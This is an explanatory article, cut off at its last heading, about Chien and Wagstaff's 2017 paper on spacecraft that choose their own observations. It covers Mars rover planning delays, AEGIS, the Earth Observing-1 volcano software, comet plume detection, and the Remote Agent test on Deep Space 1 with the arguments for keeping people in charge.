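# Chien and Wagstaff's 2017 paper "Robotic space exploration agents"

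## The 2017 paper and the problem it addresses

*Robotic Space Exploration Agents* (2017) is a short article by Steve Chien and Kiri Wagstaff, who were both computer scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that operates many of the agency's planetary spacecraft. It concerns onboard autonomy, meaning software that lets a spacecraft make decisions without waiting for a command from Earth. Chien and Wagstaff claim that spacecraft that make their own exploration decisions can carry out traditional investigations more efficiently and make observations that would otherwise be impossible. Their example of the second benefit is responding to a short-lived plume, a jet of gas, ice or dust, at a comet millions of miles from Earth. "Agents" is a term from artificial intelligence for systems that observe their surroundings and choose actions based on what they find. "Spacecraft"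 covers rovers as well as orbiters and probes.

Both authors had built software of the kind they recommended. In 2017 Chien was a senior research scientist on autonomous space systems. According to JPL's *Official Bio*, Chien led the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), software that analysed images on board the Earth Observing-1 satellite and changed its observing plan. Wagstaff was a principal data scientist in JPL's machine learning group. Oregon State University's staff page *Kiri Wagstaff* lists a 2008 award for advancing machine learning on board Earth science missions.

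The article is a short position piece, published on 21 June 2017 in the Focus section of *Science Robotics* (volume 2, issue 7). In the same issue, Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017) described software that picked rock targets for an instrument on the Curiosity rover, in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*. Journalists covered the two papers together, as in Popular Science's *The Curiosity rover and other spacecraft are learning to think for themselves*, but the measured results in that coverage come from Francis and colleagues. Chien also co-wrote a survey for the journal that month, *Review on space robotics* (Gao and Chien, 2017), which covered the field's history and concepts and set out a technical road map for the coming decades. Chien, Visentin and Basich (2024) covered the next seven years in *Exploring beyond Earth using space robotics*. This account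 of Chien and Wagstaff's argument is based on the abstract, JPL's press release of 22 June, *A.I. Will Prepare Robots for the Unknown* (NASA, 2017), and news reports that quote the article.

Chien and Wagstaff objected to the way people directed spacecraft at the time, which left many small decisions to a team millions of kilometres away, but neither proposed removing people altogether. In JPL's release, Chien compared the goal to "a smart assistant" that works with the scientist, and Wagstaff saw "a strong role for high-level human direction" for the foreseeable future.

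### How people on Earth run a spacecraft

Most spacecraft follow instructions that people wrote in advance. A ground team of scientists and engineers studies the data a spacecraft sends down, plans its next work and sends up the commands. The spacecraft carries them out and waits for more. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes how JPL divides this work. One group of engineers handles the downlink, a term for both the sending of data from a spacecraft to Earth and the limited capacity for it. They review the spacecraft's condition and report it to uplink planners, who prepare the next commands.

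The rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004, followed this loop once a day. Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009) recount in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* that each rover sent its data late in the Martian afternoon and shut down for the night. The team analysed the data overnight and wrote the next day's instructions, which the rover received in the morning. A sol, or Martian day, lasts about 24 hours 40 minutes, so team members got up about 40 minutes later each day, a schedule they could not sustain for a long mission. They moved to weekday shifts on Earth time. The rovers then did less each week, because one shift might have to plan two or three sols, during which a rover could drive only once.

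Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has the same difficulty. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017), which Wagstaff co-wrote, classed 41% of the mission's sols as "restricted". Before a restricted sol, the rover's end-of-day data reach Earth late in the working day, and planners start on them the next morning. The rover begins its next Martian day without new commands, and the finished plan waits until the Martian morning after that. The team avoids a long drive on the sol in between because planners would then have no pictures of the rover's new surroundings to work from. Gaines and colleagues also examined three of Curiosity's campaigns sol by sol. In each, a large share of the sols brought no significant progress towards the campaign's goals, and the main causes appeared to be restricted sols and difficult terrain.

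In a passage that Inverse quotes, Chien and Wagstaff write that rover science is pre-planned and "constrained to the local area visible from the previous day's downlink". Orbital images can show that a region looks promising, but, as Gaines and colleagues explain, the team needs the rover's own data to learn which targets are worth measuring. When a rover finishes a drive, it is surrounded by rocks that nobody on Earth has seen. Ordinarily, it cannot aim at a chosen rock until it has sent its pictures to Earth and received a new plan. Chien and Wagstaff want robots that can respond to unexpected conditions "without sitting idle until the next Earth command arrives".

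The ground team uses much of its shift to plan and schedule, which means choosing activities that serve a goal and timing them to stay within limits on power, time and data. For Spirit and Opportunity, scientists proposed observations and planners simulated the energy these would use. The planners then deleted or shortened observations until the forecast fell within limits. Such forecasts are uncertain because dust in the air changes how much sunlight reaches the solar panels, and the time a drive takes depends on the ground. Curiosity's planners allow for this by dividing the sol into blocks and adding spare time to each, so the rover may have to wait if it finishes a block early. Onboard scheduling software could work from the time and energy actually left and start the next activity sooner.

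### How long a command takes

Changing working hours cannot remove the part of the delay caused by the signal's travel time. Round-trip light time, the time a radio signal takes to reach Earth and return, is the shortest possible wait for a human decision. For a spacecraft at distance *d*, it equals 2*d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). NASA gives the average distance to Jupiter as 480 million miles, or about 772 million kilometres, and Jupiter's moon Europa is at effectively the same distance. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.37 light-years away.

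| Destination | Distance | One-way light time | Round-trip light time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars (average) | 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Europa (average) | 772 million km | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Alpha Centauri | 4.37 light-years | 4.37 years | 8.74 years |

Signal delays vary because the planets move. Barrett and colleagues give a round-trip time of 6 to 44 minutes for Mars. According to JPL's *NASA's Europa Probe Gets a Hotline to Earth*, data from Europa Clipper, the NASA probe now on its way to Jupiter, will take 33 to 52 minutes to reach Earth from there. A round trip would therefore take 66 to 104 minutes.

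In an example with invented timings, a plume erupts on Europa for half an hour, and a passing spacecraft photographs it in the first second. The photograph reaches Earth at minute 43, when the plume has been over for 13 minutes. A command sent without any discussion or checking would reach the spacecraft at minute 86, nearly an hour too late. Even with Jupiter at its nearest, it would arrive at minute 66. If software on the spacecraft could recognise the plume and turn the instruments in five minutes, the spacecraft would have 25 minutes left to study the eruption.

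A spacecraft can observe a plume on command from Earth only if the plume lasts longer than the round-trip light time plus the time people take to decide. Spirit and Opportunity's planners had about ten hours to prepare a set of commands. If planners took that long for Europa, a plume there would have to last nearly eleven and a half hours.

Real missions have already faced this problem. *Agile Science* (Chien, Bue and colleagues, 2014), which Wagstaff co-wrote, gives the example of the European probe Rosetta. It flew past the asteroid Lutetia in 2010 at about 15 kilometres per second. The flyby lasted less than an hour, and a signal needed about an hour to reach Earth and return. On such flybys, operators estimate in advance where the interesting features will be and schedule each observation for a fixed time, so they cannot use the early pictures to change the later ones.

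"Impossible" here means only that distance rules out a second, better look at a brief event, prompted by the first look. In the illustration, the spacecraft takes the first photograph whatever software it carries, and scientists will eventually find the plume in it. They can also plan ahead for plumes that keep going, such as those on Saturn's moon Enceladus, which the Cassini spacecraft photographed.

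A radio signal takes 25 minutes on average to travel to Mars and back, but the planning cycle takes a sol or more, so most of a rover's wait comes from relay times, working hours and the labour of planning. More shifts and more relay orbiters would shorten the wait, and Spirit and Opportunity's team did at first work around the clock on Mars time. Except for brief events such as dust devils, the argument for onboard decisions on Mars is mainly about efficiency. The argument that controllers on Earth cannot respond in time gets stronger for more distant missions.

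### Which decisions would move on board

Chien and Wagstaff focus mainly on science autonomy, the onboard ability to decide what to observe or which data to send home first. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025), on a proposed Moon rover, distinguishes this from driving autonomy, the ability to get safely from place to place. A rover can have much of one and little of the other. The Endurance rover would need driving autonomy to do its job, but the workshop treated science autonomy as a compelling extra.

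Where the software runs also matters. In December 2025 the Perseverance rover made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had plotted on Earth from orbital images. JPL's engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover before sending them to Mars. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with AEGIS, which runs on the rover and selects its own targets. Planning by AI on the ground can save the team labour, but the pictures still have to come down and the commands go up, so it would be too slow to respond to the half-hour plume.

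Responding on board requires several programs to work in sequence, as Chien and colleagues describe in their 2014 paper. The first searches each new image for features that the science team has specified, such as a bright region just outside the edge of a comet. Another converts the feature's position in the image into a position on the comet, then calculates when the spacecraft's path, the comet's rotation and the sunlight will allow another view. This produces an observation request with a priority, a start time and an end time. A scheduler fits the request into the existing plan if its priority is high enough. People still make the important choices, because the science team sets the list of features and the priorities before the encounter, and the software applies them when nobody on Earth could do so in time.

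Novelty detection is meant to find things that nobody thought to put on a list of features. It looks for observations that do not fit a model of what is normal. Wagstaff described two versions to JPL. Where scientists know a place well, they can build the "model of normality" beforehand. In a new environment, the spacecraft would build the model from its own observations, and so could recognise things that its designers had not anticipated.

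Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *VAD4Space*, tested several ways of doing this on archived images from Curiosity and from a lunar orbiter. They trained each system on ordinary terrain alone. One of the methods, PaDiM, reduces each patch of an image to a list of numbers, *x*, that describe its appearance. From the ordinary images it learns the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that records how much the numbers usually vary and how they vary together. The score for a new patch is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

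√[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)]

For a single measurement, this score is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If ordinary rocks had an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, a rock with a brightness of 120 would score 4. Patches with high scores go to the top of the queue for scientists to look at or for the spacecraft to send to Earth.

A high score means that something is unusual, but not necessarily that it is worth knowing about. To build the Curiosity test set, two experts marked everything they considered geologically novel in 477 images. The marked features fall into eight kinds, which include meteorites and mineral veins but also drill holes, brushed spots and dumped piles of powder, all made by the rover. The score measures only distance from the average, so it gives a spacecraft with room for one more image no basis for sending the meteorite instead of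 its own drill hole.

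## The case for spacecraft that choose their own observations

According to Popular Science's account of their article, Chien and Wagstaff saw three drawbacks to controlling spacecraft from Earth. A spacecraft sits idle while it waits for commands, some events end before a command can arrive, and the link to Earth cannot carry everything the instruments record. By 2017, engineers had used software on Mars rovers and Earth-orbiting satellites to deal with each problem. Chien and Wagstaff's own example, a spacecraft responding to a comet plume, had not gone beyond studies.

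### Time lost while a rover waits

Curiosity often finishes a drive in the middle of the day, with several hours of daylight left for measurements, according to Raymond Francis, JPL's lead system engineer for AEGIS, in Government Executive's *The Mars Robot Making Decisions on Its Own* (2017). Francis and Estlin explain in *Automating Science on Mars* (2018) that the rover could fill this time with panoramas and pictures of the sky, which don't need precise aim. Its laser instrument, ChemCam, does, because it vaporises a spot less than a millimetre wide on a rock up to seven metres away. The light from the hot gas shows which elements the rock contains. Before AEGIS, the team sometimes had ChemCam fire at a fixed angle after a drive and measure whatever was there. Half the time it hit soil, which interests the scientists much less than rocks do, Francis said in NASA JPL's *Laser-targeting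 A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017).

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) replaced the fixed angle with a search, which Estlin, Gaines and colleagues (2014) describe in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*. The rover takes a greyscale picture with its navigation camera. A program called Rockster finds sharp changes in brightness, which tend to be the edges of objects, then joins neighbouring pieces of edge and keeps the closed outlines. On Mars, a closed outline is usually a rock. AEGIS measures the brightness, size, shape and position of each one, and discards any that are too small, out of the laser's range or overlapping the rover's body.

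It then gives each remaining rock a score:

*f* = β₁α₁*x*₁ + β₂α₂*x*₂ + … + βₙαₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a measured property, such as brightness. The scientists set α to +1 if they want a high value and −1 if they want a low one, and they choose a weight β between 0 and 1 for how much the property matters. Suppose they want bright, large rocks, and both properties run from 0 to 1. Rock A has a brightness of 0.9 and a size of 0.4, and rock B has a brightness of 0.5 and a size of 1. If the scientists give brightness a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.5, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.0. If they give both a weight of 1, A scores 1.3 and B scores 1.5. The rover then aims ChemCam at the middle of the rock with the higher score and fires at a small grid of points.

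All this has to run on a 133 MHz flight computer. Estlin and colleagues' desktop machine analysed a typical image in less than a second. On Mars the process is slower, but still short compared with an afternoon of waiting. It takes four to eight minutes, including taking the picture and calculating distances, according to Francis, Estlin and colleagues in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument*.

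The science team used AEGIS 54 times between 13 May 2016 and 7 April 2017, as Emspak (2017) reports in *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*. Francis and colleagues found that, over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving, through terrain the rover had not visited before, AEGIS selected the scientists' preferred material more than 93% of the time. They would expect about 24% without intelligent targeting.

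Popular Science reported that AEGIS chose the same target as a human 93% of the time, but the paper's abstract supports only the narrower result about material. For much of that year the scientists wanted bedrock, because they were surveying how the chemistry of a mudstone formation changed along the route. If the laser hit bedrock, AEGIS had selected the right material, even if a geologist would have preferred a different piece.

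On separate occasions, the extra measurements showed that AEGIS's targets were rich in chlorine or silica, and the team used these results to plan the next day's work. By March 2018, the software had gathered data on more than 130 targets. Francis and Estlin write that ChemCam would have observed none of them without onboard autonomy. Blind shots would presumably have hit something at many of the same stops, though. Some scientists on the mission hesitated at first to let a computer choose. Francis replied that AEGIS was "running during periods when humans can't do this job at all". The fair comparison is therefore with a blind shot or an idle laser, and AEGIS clearly does better than either.

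AEGIS can also correct the aim when people have already chosen the target. Some of the most informative features on Mars are mineral veins less than 5 millimetres wide. An error of 2 milliradians, about a tenth of a degree, moves the laser spot 6 millimetres at a distance of three metres, which is enough to miss such a vein. AEGIS takes a close-up with ChemCam's camera, finds the vein and centres the laser on it, which adds 90 to 100 seconds. The team used this option only twice in the first year, and both shots would otherwise have missed, according to Popular Science. After a miss, the team can lose a day, or the whole measurement if the rover is about to drive away.

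### Events that end too soon

A rock will still be there tomorrow, but a lava flow or a flood may have changed. ASE, the software on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, responded to such changes in a repeating loop. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, use Mount Etna to explain the loop:

1. The ground team sends up a list of targets, and the onboard planner, CASPER, schedules images of them.
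2. The satellite photographs Etna with Hyperion, an instrument that records 220 bands of visible and infrared light.
3. Software reads back 12 of the bands and classifies the pixels, looking for the infrared signature of hot lava.
4. It compares the result with the science goals. If the volcano is quiet, the satellite does not send the image to Earth. If there is fresh lava, the software issues a new goal, which is to observe Etna again.
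5. CASPER revises the schedule to make room for the new observation.
6. Another program turns the schedule into detailed commands, checks them against safety limits and carries them out. The satellite photographs Etna again, and the loop starts over.

CASPER adds the new observation to the schedule, then repairs any conflicts, such as two activities that together need more power than the satellite has. It picks one conflict, tries a remedy such as moving or deleting an activity, and repeats until no conflicts remain. This was difficult because the computer was so slow. ASE could use about 4 million instructions per second, while a desktop computer of the time could run 2,000 to 3,000 million. A fully detailed plan for one week would have needed 224 megabytes of memory, but CASPER had 32, so it planned in detail only about six hours ahead and kept the rest of the week in outline.

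ASE first triggered its own follow-up observations in April 2004. Remote Agent, which planned activities on board the Deep Space One probe in 1999, did not analyse science data in this way. For floods, ASE's software counted the water pixels in an image and compared the total with that from an earlier image of the same place. If the water had spread, the software could request images of neighbouring areas from CASPER on later orbits to find the flood's edge. The team used ASE data to follow a rare monsoon flood in Australia's Diamantina river basin. Chien said the same technology had tracked fires.

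The best-known case is the eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which began on 20 March 2010. NASA JPL reported that the satellite's software detected the eruption and directed its instruments at the volcano on 24, 29 and 30 March. Researchers had the data in less than 24 hours, compared with three weeks under the earlier manual process. Computers on the ground then estimated that the volcano was giving off more than a billion watts of heat and over six tons of lava a second. *Observing Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull 2010 eruptions with the autonomous NASA Volcano Sensor Web* (Davies, Chien and colleagues, 2013) reports that the satellite had made 50 pairs of observations by 5 June. The estimates of the lava flow were too low but followed its broad rise and fall. Cloud affected about half of the data.

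Much of this automation ran on Earth. The Volcano Sensor Web was a network that used alerts from other satellites, aviation authorities and ground instruments to request images from Earth Observing-1. As Davies, Chien and colleagues (2015) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in the NASA Volcano Sensorweb*, a planner on the ground called ASPEN fitted these requests into the satellite's schedule. On board, ASE analysed the heat data, and CASPER could reschedule observations if the software detected something. The Iceland example is therefore good evidence that software can replace weeks of manual planning, but weaker evidence that the software must be on the spacecraft. Unlike a comet probe, a satellite in low Earth orbit has about eight chances a day to receive commands, and its signals take only a fraction of a second to arrive.

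Chien and colleagues applied the idea to comets and asteroids in their 2014 study, *Agile Science*. Their plume detector outlines the comet, as if stretching a rubber band around it, and searches a ring just outside that outline. The science team can require the plume to appear in several consecutive images before the spacecraft responds. A simple scheduler can then take the highest-priority requests and run command sequences that people have prepared. CASPER can instead build a completely new plan, but it needs more computing power and is harder to test.

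In this study, the prototypes ran on a workstation rather than on a spacecraft, and the team was building a testbed with a RAD750, the type of processor that Curiosity carries. Missions still relied on people on Earth to detect and respond to plumes, according to *Automatic Detection and Tracking of Plumes from 67P/Churyumov-Gerasimenko in Rosetta/OSIRIS Image Sequences*.

Analyzing images during a flyby leaves less time for follow-up observations. The 2014 paper mentions this trade-off but gives no figures for it. In *Autonomous Onboard Science Data Analysis for Comet Missions*, Thompson, Tran and colleagues (2012) found that a similar plume detector took about 0.3 seconds to analyze an image 500 pixels across and 7 seconds for one 2,500 pixels across. On a flight computer 300 times slower, roughly the gap that AEGIS's designers expected between a desktop and Curiosity, the small image would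 take 90 seconds and the large one 35 minutes. On a flyby of less than an hour, the spacecraft would do better to search the small image and save its sharpest camera for the follow-up.

Thompson and colleagues tried the detector on 27 archived images of comets and asteroids. It found the plumes in 8 of the 12 images that had them and raised no false alarms in the other 15. The plumes it missed filled most of the frame. They then simulated 1,000 outbursts on a comet, with a spacecraft in orbit around it, and counted how many the spacecraft could observe again:

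| Response to an outburst lasting 16 days | Share with follow-up observations |
|---|---|
| Ground team, 14-day planning cycle | about 25% |
| Ground team, 7-day planning cycle | 65% |
| Software on board | 95% |

The simulation tested whether the plume would be visible and in sunlight, but not whether the detector would find it, so 95% is an upper limit. A ground team that planned twice as fast would achieve more than half of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues concluded that an onboard response seemed vital for any follow-up of outbursts shorter than a day.

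A detector may also fail on a comet unlike those it was trained on. In *Autonomous Onboard Surface Feature Detection for Flyby Missions* (2014), Fuchs, Bue and colleagues, including Chien and Wagstaff, trained a program to find bright patches on one comet and tested it on another. After training on Tempel 1, it did well enough on Hartley 2 to aim an instrument. When it was trained on Hartley 2 and tested on Tempel 1, about half of its most confident detections were wrong. Fuchs and colleagues thought the method best suited to familiar kinds of target, or to places that a spacecraft had already flown past. This is a serious limit, because flybys often go to places that no spacecraft has visited.

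### More data than the downlink can carry

Earth Observing-1's three instruments recorded more than 20 gigabits for each observation. Chien and colleagues found that volcanic activity typically covered only 5 to 30 pixels of a 256-by-1,024-pixel image, or at most about one pixel in 8,700. By sending only those pixels, their positions and a few key bands, ASE could reduce the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The satellite could still send the whole image when it was of interest.

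On Mars, dust devils raise the same problem. These small whirlwinds appear without warning, so a rover has to take many pictures to catch one, and most of the pictures show an empty plain. The WATCH program, which Opportunity used to photograph dust devils, helped to sort the pictures. The rovers' dust-devil software compares a series of images to find areas where something has moved, so a rover can send the images with movement first. Fukunaga, Biesiadecki and colleagues (2006) describe the dust-devil and cloud detectors as the first autonomous science software on the Mars rovers. JPL says WATCH later evolved into AEGIS, although AEGIS looks for outlines in a single image rather than movement between images.

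The search for plumes needs even more pictures. Thompson, Bunte and colleagues (2012), in *Image processing onboard spacecraft for autonomous plume detection*, point out that it is hard to predict where or when a plume will appear. A spacecraft therefore has to collect long sequences of nearly identical images, which take up so much storage and downlink that missions cannot sustain a survey. Onboard software could check each image and discard those without plumes, so that the spacecraft could keep watching.

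The Intelligent Payload Experiment (IPEX), a satellite small enough to hold in two hands, tested this kind of selection from December 2013 to January 2015. It was a trial for HyspIRI, a proposed Earth-observing mission that would have collected about 5.5 terabytes a day, according to eoPortal. Chien, Doubleday, Wagstaff and colleagues (2017) report in *Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload Experiment CubeSat Mission* that IPEX classified its images on board and could send a map of the classes instead of the image. Other software picked out visually striking regions, and the planning software CASPER adjusted the plan to fit the available storage, power and downlink. The aim for HyspIRI was to cut the data needed for urgent products by a factor of twenty, according to NASA JPL's *Intelligent Payload Experiment*.

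### Who sets the criteria

In all of these systems, people decide what is interesting and the software applies their decision. Curiosity's scientists can change AEGIS's settings each time they use it, asking for bedrock one day and dark loose stones another. For the volcano network, scientists define "observation campaigns" that specify which alerts should trigger which observations (Chien, Davies and colleagues, 2011, *Integrating Multiple Space and Ground Sensors to Track Volcanic Activity*). In the Agile Science study, the science team sets how bright or large a feature must be to count.

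Machine learning changes how people express these choices. ASE's scientists wrote their first classifiers by hand after studying Hyperion images, which took considerable effort. The team later trained programs on images that an expert had labelled, so the labels expressed the expert's judgement. The best of these programs matched or beat the handwritten rules. IPEX moved furthest from a list of named features by searching for striking regions, but people still chose how to measure what was striking.

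Francis compared AEGIS to cruise control in a car, where a computer is good at holding an exact speed but the driver decides where to go. On Curiosity, scientists decide where the rover drives and what kind of rock it should look for, and AEGIS picks the individual rock.

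## The case for keeping people in charge of the decisions

If AEGIS picks an uninteresting rock, Curiosity loses a few minutes of laser time. But a bad decision about power, fuel or pointing can end the mission, because nobody can travel to a probe near Jupiter to repair it. People who run missions have therefore been slow to let software make such decisions.

Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe (2021) state the sceptics' argument in *Autonomy for Space Robots* before answering it. Deep-space missions are so rare and risky that managers are unlikely to trust software with critical decisions. A spacecraft may meet situations too numerous and too poorly understood for a machine to reason about, while a ground team has many kinds of experts and far more computing power. Even at the edge of the solar system, the signal delay is only hours, and Cassini succeeded at Saturn with people making the decisions.

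Nesnas and his co-authors, who work at JPL and favour more onboard autonomy, call this argument reasonable but reply that it depends on two conditions. People must be able to predict roughly what will happen, and the spacecraft must have the power, time and communications to wait for them. Both conditions held for Cassini, because operators can calculate an orbit and write commands weeks ahead. It is harder to predict what will happen when a spacecraft touches a surface. On Mars, the Spirit rover broke through a crust and got stuck in the loose material below. A lander on Europa would touch a surface that nobody has touched before, with little time before its power ran out.

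Cassini's designers also let it make some decisions itself. To enter orbit around Saturn, it had to fire its main engine at the right time. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, explains that if the engine shut down, the software would switch to the backup, calculate how much more the speed had to change and restart the burn.

Deep-space probes commonly carry such fault protection, which is separate from any software that chooses observations. If it cannot fix a failure, it cancels the current commands and puts the spacecraft into safe mode, a basic state in which the spacecraft can survive for days or weeks while people find a fix. This limits the damage a bad choice of observation can do. It helps less during a flyby, because a spacecraft that stops working then loses the encounter. According to Nesnas and colleagues, operators often disable or restrict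 fault protection during critical events in case it does something unexpected and endangers the mission.

### The Remote Agent experiment

In May 1999 NASA handed control of the Deep Space 1 probe to the Remote Agent software. The probe had launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains that operators gave Remote Agent goals instead of the usual timed commands. The goals included taking pictures of asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine for up to 12 hours.

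Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner chose and scheduled activities to meet the goals. If a goal required a picture of an asteroid, for example, the planner added a turn to point the camera at it. An executive broke each activity into commands, sent them and checked the results. A diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared the commands and sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out which part had failed.

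JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* describes what would happen if the camera stopped responding. The executive would first try a quick fix from Livingstone, such as turning the camera off and on. If that failed, it would request a new plan from the planner. If the problem was too serious, Remote Agent would stop and wait for help from Earth. The ground team or the probe's fault protection could also shut Remote Agent down with a single command.

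The developers had prepared a 12-hour trial to build confidence, followed by a six-day test. Deep Space 1's managers asked for less engine time, to keep the probe on course for an asteroid, so the developers shortened the six-day test to two days. An unrelated fault then used up a week of the schedule, and the managers skipped the 12-hour trial.

The test began on the morning of 17 May. Almost at once, the planner began searching for a plan differently than it had on the ground. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, traced the difference to the spacecraft's list of asteroids, which did not match the one on the test machine. The plan was correct, but they admitted that their unease had mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics.

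The team then simulated a camera that would not switch off, and Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera on. Remote Agent took its navigation pictures and started the ion engine. At about seven the next morning, the team realised that it had not turned the engine off. Remote Agent's executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger.

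The cause was a timing error between two tasks in the executive, each of which relied on signals from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe the sequence:

1. The first task checked whether a new signal had arrived. None had, so it prepared to pause until the next one.
2. A signal arrived after the check but before the pause.
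3. The first task paused anyway, having missed the signal.
4. The second task was waiting for a signal from the first, so neither could continue.

Programmers call this a deadlock. They can prevent it by making the check and the pause a single step that no other task can interrupt. The developers had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the error, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

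The ground team used direct commands to gather information, then stopped the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the error, and soon had a correction ready. Deep Space 1's managers decided not to send it, because it had not been tested enough and the error was unlikely to recur in a short run. The managers did accept a new six-hour test, which the developers designed and tried out overnight.

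Remote Agent took control again on 21 May and handled three more simulated failures. It reset an electronics unit, detected that a sensor was giving a false reading, and switched to other thrusters when one stuck shut. In a second real fault, a message about the ion engine never reached Remote Agent, so its record of the engine's state was wrong. The error did no harm, but the team had not found its cause when they published their report.

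Remote Agent had by then met all of its test objectives, about 70% of them before the deadlock. The objectives were a list of functions to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure, so it could meet them all without running error-free. It also took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan on a quarter of the probe's processor, too long to respond to a plume that lasts half an hour.

A cautious manager can fairly point out that thousands of test runs had not revealed an error that appeared within a day in space, and that people had to step in. During an orbit insertion, an engine that failed to stop could have ruined the mission. Supporters can reply that the planner and Livingstone made sound decisions, and that any program running several tasks at once can have a timing error, whether or not it makes plans. The limits on Remote Agent's authority also worked, since the team stopped it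 without losing the spacecraft and trusted it with a new test three days later.

### More behaviours than anyone can test

In 1997, Deep Space 1's project manager, David Lehman, objected that flight software was already hard to test and asked the developers whether Remote Agent wouldn't make it harder. Operators can rehearse a fixed list of commands before they send it, but a planner may produce a list that nobody has seen.

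Realistic tests were also scarce. One of the most faithful copies of the spacecraft ran no faster than real time, and the team could complete only 10 tests on it in four weeks. They ran hundreds more on simpler simulators, and chose the planner's tests so that every pair of setting values occurred together at least once. Ten settings with five possible values each have nearly 9.8 million combinations, but a few dozen tests can cover every pair. This method found most of the planner's known bugs, but it could not reliably find failures that depended on three values at once. The team discovered one such failure, which depended on the engine's start-up time, the length of a turn and the time left before the next navigation pictures.

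For the two-day test, Bernard and colleagues tried a more selective method. The planner might have to make a new plan at any of the test's 172,800 seconds. The engineers identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at and around them. They found two more bugs, and calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan about 0.5% of the time, or for some 14 minutes in total. They then wrote a procedure for the ground team to follow if that happened.

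A model checker, a program that works through every order in which several tasks can run, is better suited to finding timing errors. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and an ordinary test tries only one of them. In 1997 Havelund and colleagues used a model checker on part of the executive and found five errors, one of the same form as the later deadlock. The programmers wrote the faulty code after that study, and nobody ran a model checker on it. After the flight, Havelund's group took up a challenge to find the error without being told where it was. They started on a Friday afternoon and found it by Sunday morning.

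This is strong evidence that the deadlock was avoidable, but it answers only part of the objection. In the 1997 study, it took about 12 person-weeks to turn part of the executive into a simplified model, and a simplified model can omit an error. A model checker can prove only the properties someone has thought to specify. Bernard and colleagues acknowledged that they had no method for describing how Remote Agent would behave in novel situations, so they could not say exactly where its reliable behaviour ended.

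Operators can also give the software fewer choices. They sometimes use orbital images to mark safe and unsafe zones, and the rover finds its own route within the safe ones. Testers still cannot try every route, but they can rule out the worst places in advance.

### Predicting and explaining what the software does

When a spacecraft follows a fixed list of commands, operators usually have one prediction to compare with the data it sends back. When a spacecraft makes decisions onboard, many outcomes are possible, and several may be correct. Castano and colleagues studied what operators would need in order to run such a spacecraft, using a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton.

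The team's scientists would begin by requesting more observations than the spacecraft could make, instead of cutting the list until it fit. They would rank the requests and attach conditions, such as photographing a plume only if it is still active. They would also estimate what might vary, including how many plumes would appear and how often the camera might reset itself.

A computer would then simulate the plan thousands of times, each with different random values for these uncertainties, and group similar results. If too many of the simulated spacecraft ran short of power, the team would change the goals and run the simulation again before sending anything.

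After the flyby, operators would look for the group of predictions that best matched the data. But the slow link that makes onboard decisions useful also prevents the spacecraft from sending all the evidence behind them. If it reports no plumes, there may have been none, or the detector may have failed. Suppose scientists expect a plume in 20% of images and the detector finds 80% of plumes, with no false alarms. Each image has a 16% chance of producing a detection. One image without a detection means little, but the chance of 20 in a row is 0.84²⁰, about 3%. Operators would then have reason to suspect the detector's settings or their own estimate of how common plumes are.

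Castano and colleagues tested mock-ups of these tools with six people at JPL over three days. One scientist agreed to a colleague's extra observation, which cut the chance of getting their own observation from almost 100% to 70%, and felt that their own had been compromised. Another complained that the early estimates had not shown the 2% chance of observing all three plumes, an omission that could have led to a month of needless argument. The group's autonomy engineer said that they would now argue about rankings, because "we're never really sure what's in and out".

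The participants generally managed their tasks. However, two of the six belonged to the project, and none had a real spacecraft at stake. The study shows that operators can work with a range of outcomes, but provides little evidence about whether they would accept such a range on an expensive mission.

Remote Agent's developers had met the same demand for control. Pell and colleagues report that the developers first tried to automate as much as possible, but changed the design after working with ground operators. In the new version, operators could send individual commands as well as goals, tell the software that a sensor was faulty, and view either a summary or full details. They could start by handing over basic functions and add more as the mission went on. The spacecraft team was least comfortable with the planner, so the developers ran an identical copy on the ground to show what it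 was likely to do.

### Why adoption was slow

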